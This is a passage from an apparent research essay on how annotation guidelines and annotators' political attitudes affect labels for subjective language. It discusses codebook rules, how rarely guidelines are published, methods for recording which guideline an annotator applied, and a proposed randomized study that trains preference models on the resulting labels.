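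Hou's codebook contains several choices of this kind, although it draws on research in linguistics and other humanities. A tweet that refers to other people only indirectly, as irony often does, doesn't count as directed at anyone and so can't be toxic. Someone whose community is often the target of ironic jokes might well disagree. The codebook also lists religious content among its examples of aggressive material, and under its rules a command such as "Shut the door" makes an already aggressive tweet more aggressive. An annotator who followed these rules perfectly would reproduce Hou's judgments about irony, religion and politeness.

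Annotators sometimes help write the instructions they follow. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues changed their definitions in response to the annotators' comments during training. If another team randomly assigned those definitions to a new pool, it would correctly attribute the effect to the instructions, but the instructions would already contain some of the first annotators' views. The researchers stopped changing the definitions after training, yet one annotator recalled that the group had to devise more specific ones as the project went on. Any that the group didn't write down would still have affected the labels.

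Outsiders can at least inspect written rules if someone publishes them. A reader who dislikes how Hou's codebook treats irony could even rewrite that clause and test how many labels change. But reading a rule doesn't give anyone the power to change it in practice, and readers are more likely to notice a bad clause than a missing one.

Many researchers don't publish their guidelines. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers in leading language-technology venues between 2018 and 2025. About 34% of the tasks had guidelines that readers could obtain and that were detailed enough for them to repeat the work. The figure rose from 20% in 2018–2021 to 40% in 2022–2025.

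These percentages are rough because a language model extracted the information. On a test set of 64 tasks, its answers about guidelines differed from the researchers' agreed answers 28% of the time, though pairs of human annotators disagreed even more often. If every error had gone in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 6% or as high as 62%. The rise is more reliable, as long as the model's errors stayed about the same over time. The researchers also selected papers by searching for words such as "annotator" in titles and abstracts, so they suspect their rates are somewhat optimistic. The survey covers published research, not the private guidelines that companies use for their products.

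Readers know even less about the annotators' views. Papers reported annotators' political orientation for only 15 of the 2,667 tasks, although 543 of them dealt with subjective or social language such as hate speech, stance and humor. So for most published datasets, an outsider can't check the rules or the attitudes of the people who applied them.

### Recording the guideline behind each label

A random-assignment experiment measures the effect of *giving* people guidelines, whether or not they use them. Ruggeri and colleagues propose a way to see what annotators are doing. Annotators receive a list of guidelines that doesn't mention classes such as "subjective", and they mark the guidelines that apply to each sentence. The researchers then convert those choices into classes by a fixed rule.

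Two of their four annotators tried this on 200 sentences with 12 guidelines, five of which led to "subjective" and seven to "objective". They chose different guidelines for 115 sentences, but for 66 of those (57%) both guidelines led to the same class. An ordinary project would therefore have recorded agreement on 151 sentences, even though the annotators had different reasons for 66 of them.

This matters for attribution because two annotators who give the same label for different reasons may part ways on the next post. It would also help with three problems that labels alone can't resolve:

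- If researchers rewrite one guideline, they can check whether the labels that changed were the ones that relied on it.
- If liberal and conservative annotators cite different guidelines for the same post, that is direct evidence of selective reading.
- If annotators often find that no guideline fits, the instructions have a gap.

The pair who recorded guidelines needed about 150 minutes for 100 sentences, compared with 60 minutes for the pair who chose classes directly. Their class agreement was also slightly lower (alpha of 0.46 and 0.58 in the two batches, against 0.54 and 0.62), but the pairs were different people, so the difference is only weak evidence about the method. The finding about the 66 sentences doesn't have this problem because it comes from a single pair.

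Having annotators record which guidelines they apply may also change the labels. With this method, annotators choose which statements fit a post, and a formula produces the class. Balagopalan's feature group did something similar and found more violations than annotators who were asked for a verdict. Researchers should therefore use the same recording method under every set of detailed guidelines, or use it with a random half of the annotators to test its effect. Hiding the classes is also harder for some subjects than others. Annotators can easily guess which class a guideline about violent threats points to, so they could still decide on the class first and then look for a guideline to justify it.

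### A study that could separate the two

The most informative experiment would fill all four cells of the invented example and train preference models on the resulting labels. Researchers would recruit two pools that differ on an attitude relevant to the task, such as support for free speech. They would measure that attitude some weeks before the labeling so that the questionnaire doesn't influence the labels. Within each pool, they would randomly assign open or strict instructions. Everyone would compare the same pairs of AI replies and answer the same question. Both sets of instructions would give the same reason for collecting the labels, so that only the guidelines differed.

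For the strongest attitudes, a few hundred annotators could be enough to detect an interaction in the labels. Detecting one in the models also requires several preference models per cell, all trained from the same base model. Each should be trained on labels from a separate group of annotators, because retraining on the same labels would show only how much results vary by chance in training, not how much they vary with the choice of annotators.

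All the models would then score the same test pairs, which would be held out of training. Suppose the percentages in the example are votes for the more cautious of two replies. Under the open instructions, pool A's models should score that reply higher than the other by $\ln(60/40) = 0.41$, and pool B's should score it lower by the same amount, a difference of 0.81 between the pools. Under the strict instructions, the difference should be only 0.16, so the interaction to look for is about 0.65.

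If models from the same cell have a standard deviation of $s$ and each cell has $m$ models, the standard error of the interaction is $2s/\sqrt{m}$. With $s = 0.2$ and one model per cell, that is 0.4, and an interaction of 0.65 could easily be chance. With five models per cell, the standard error falls to 0.18, and the same interaction would be unlikely to be chance. Researchers with only one model per cell couldn't estimate $s$.

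The test pairs should include some that the strict guidelines clearly settle. If the pools' models still differ on those pairs, and the recorded guidelines show that annotators found the right clause but applied it differently, that would be the best evidence so far that opinions affect how people interpret clear rules.

Even this study couldn't prove that the measured attitude causes the difference between pools. The researchers would assign the instructions at random but not the attitudes, and supporters of free speech may also differ from other annotators in age, education or online habits. This may not matter much to a company that wants to know what would happen if it hired from the other pool, because it would be hiring people with all of these traits together.

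The study could also test the objection about authorship. Several teams with different politics could each write strict guidelines for the same one-sentence policy, and the researchers could randomly assign each annotator to one team's guidelines. If labels varied as much between the teams' guidelines as they did between the pools under open instructions, using strict guidelines would have moved the disagreement from the annotators to the people who wrote them.
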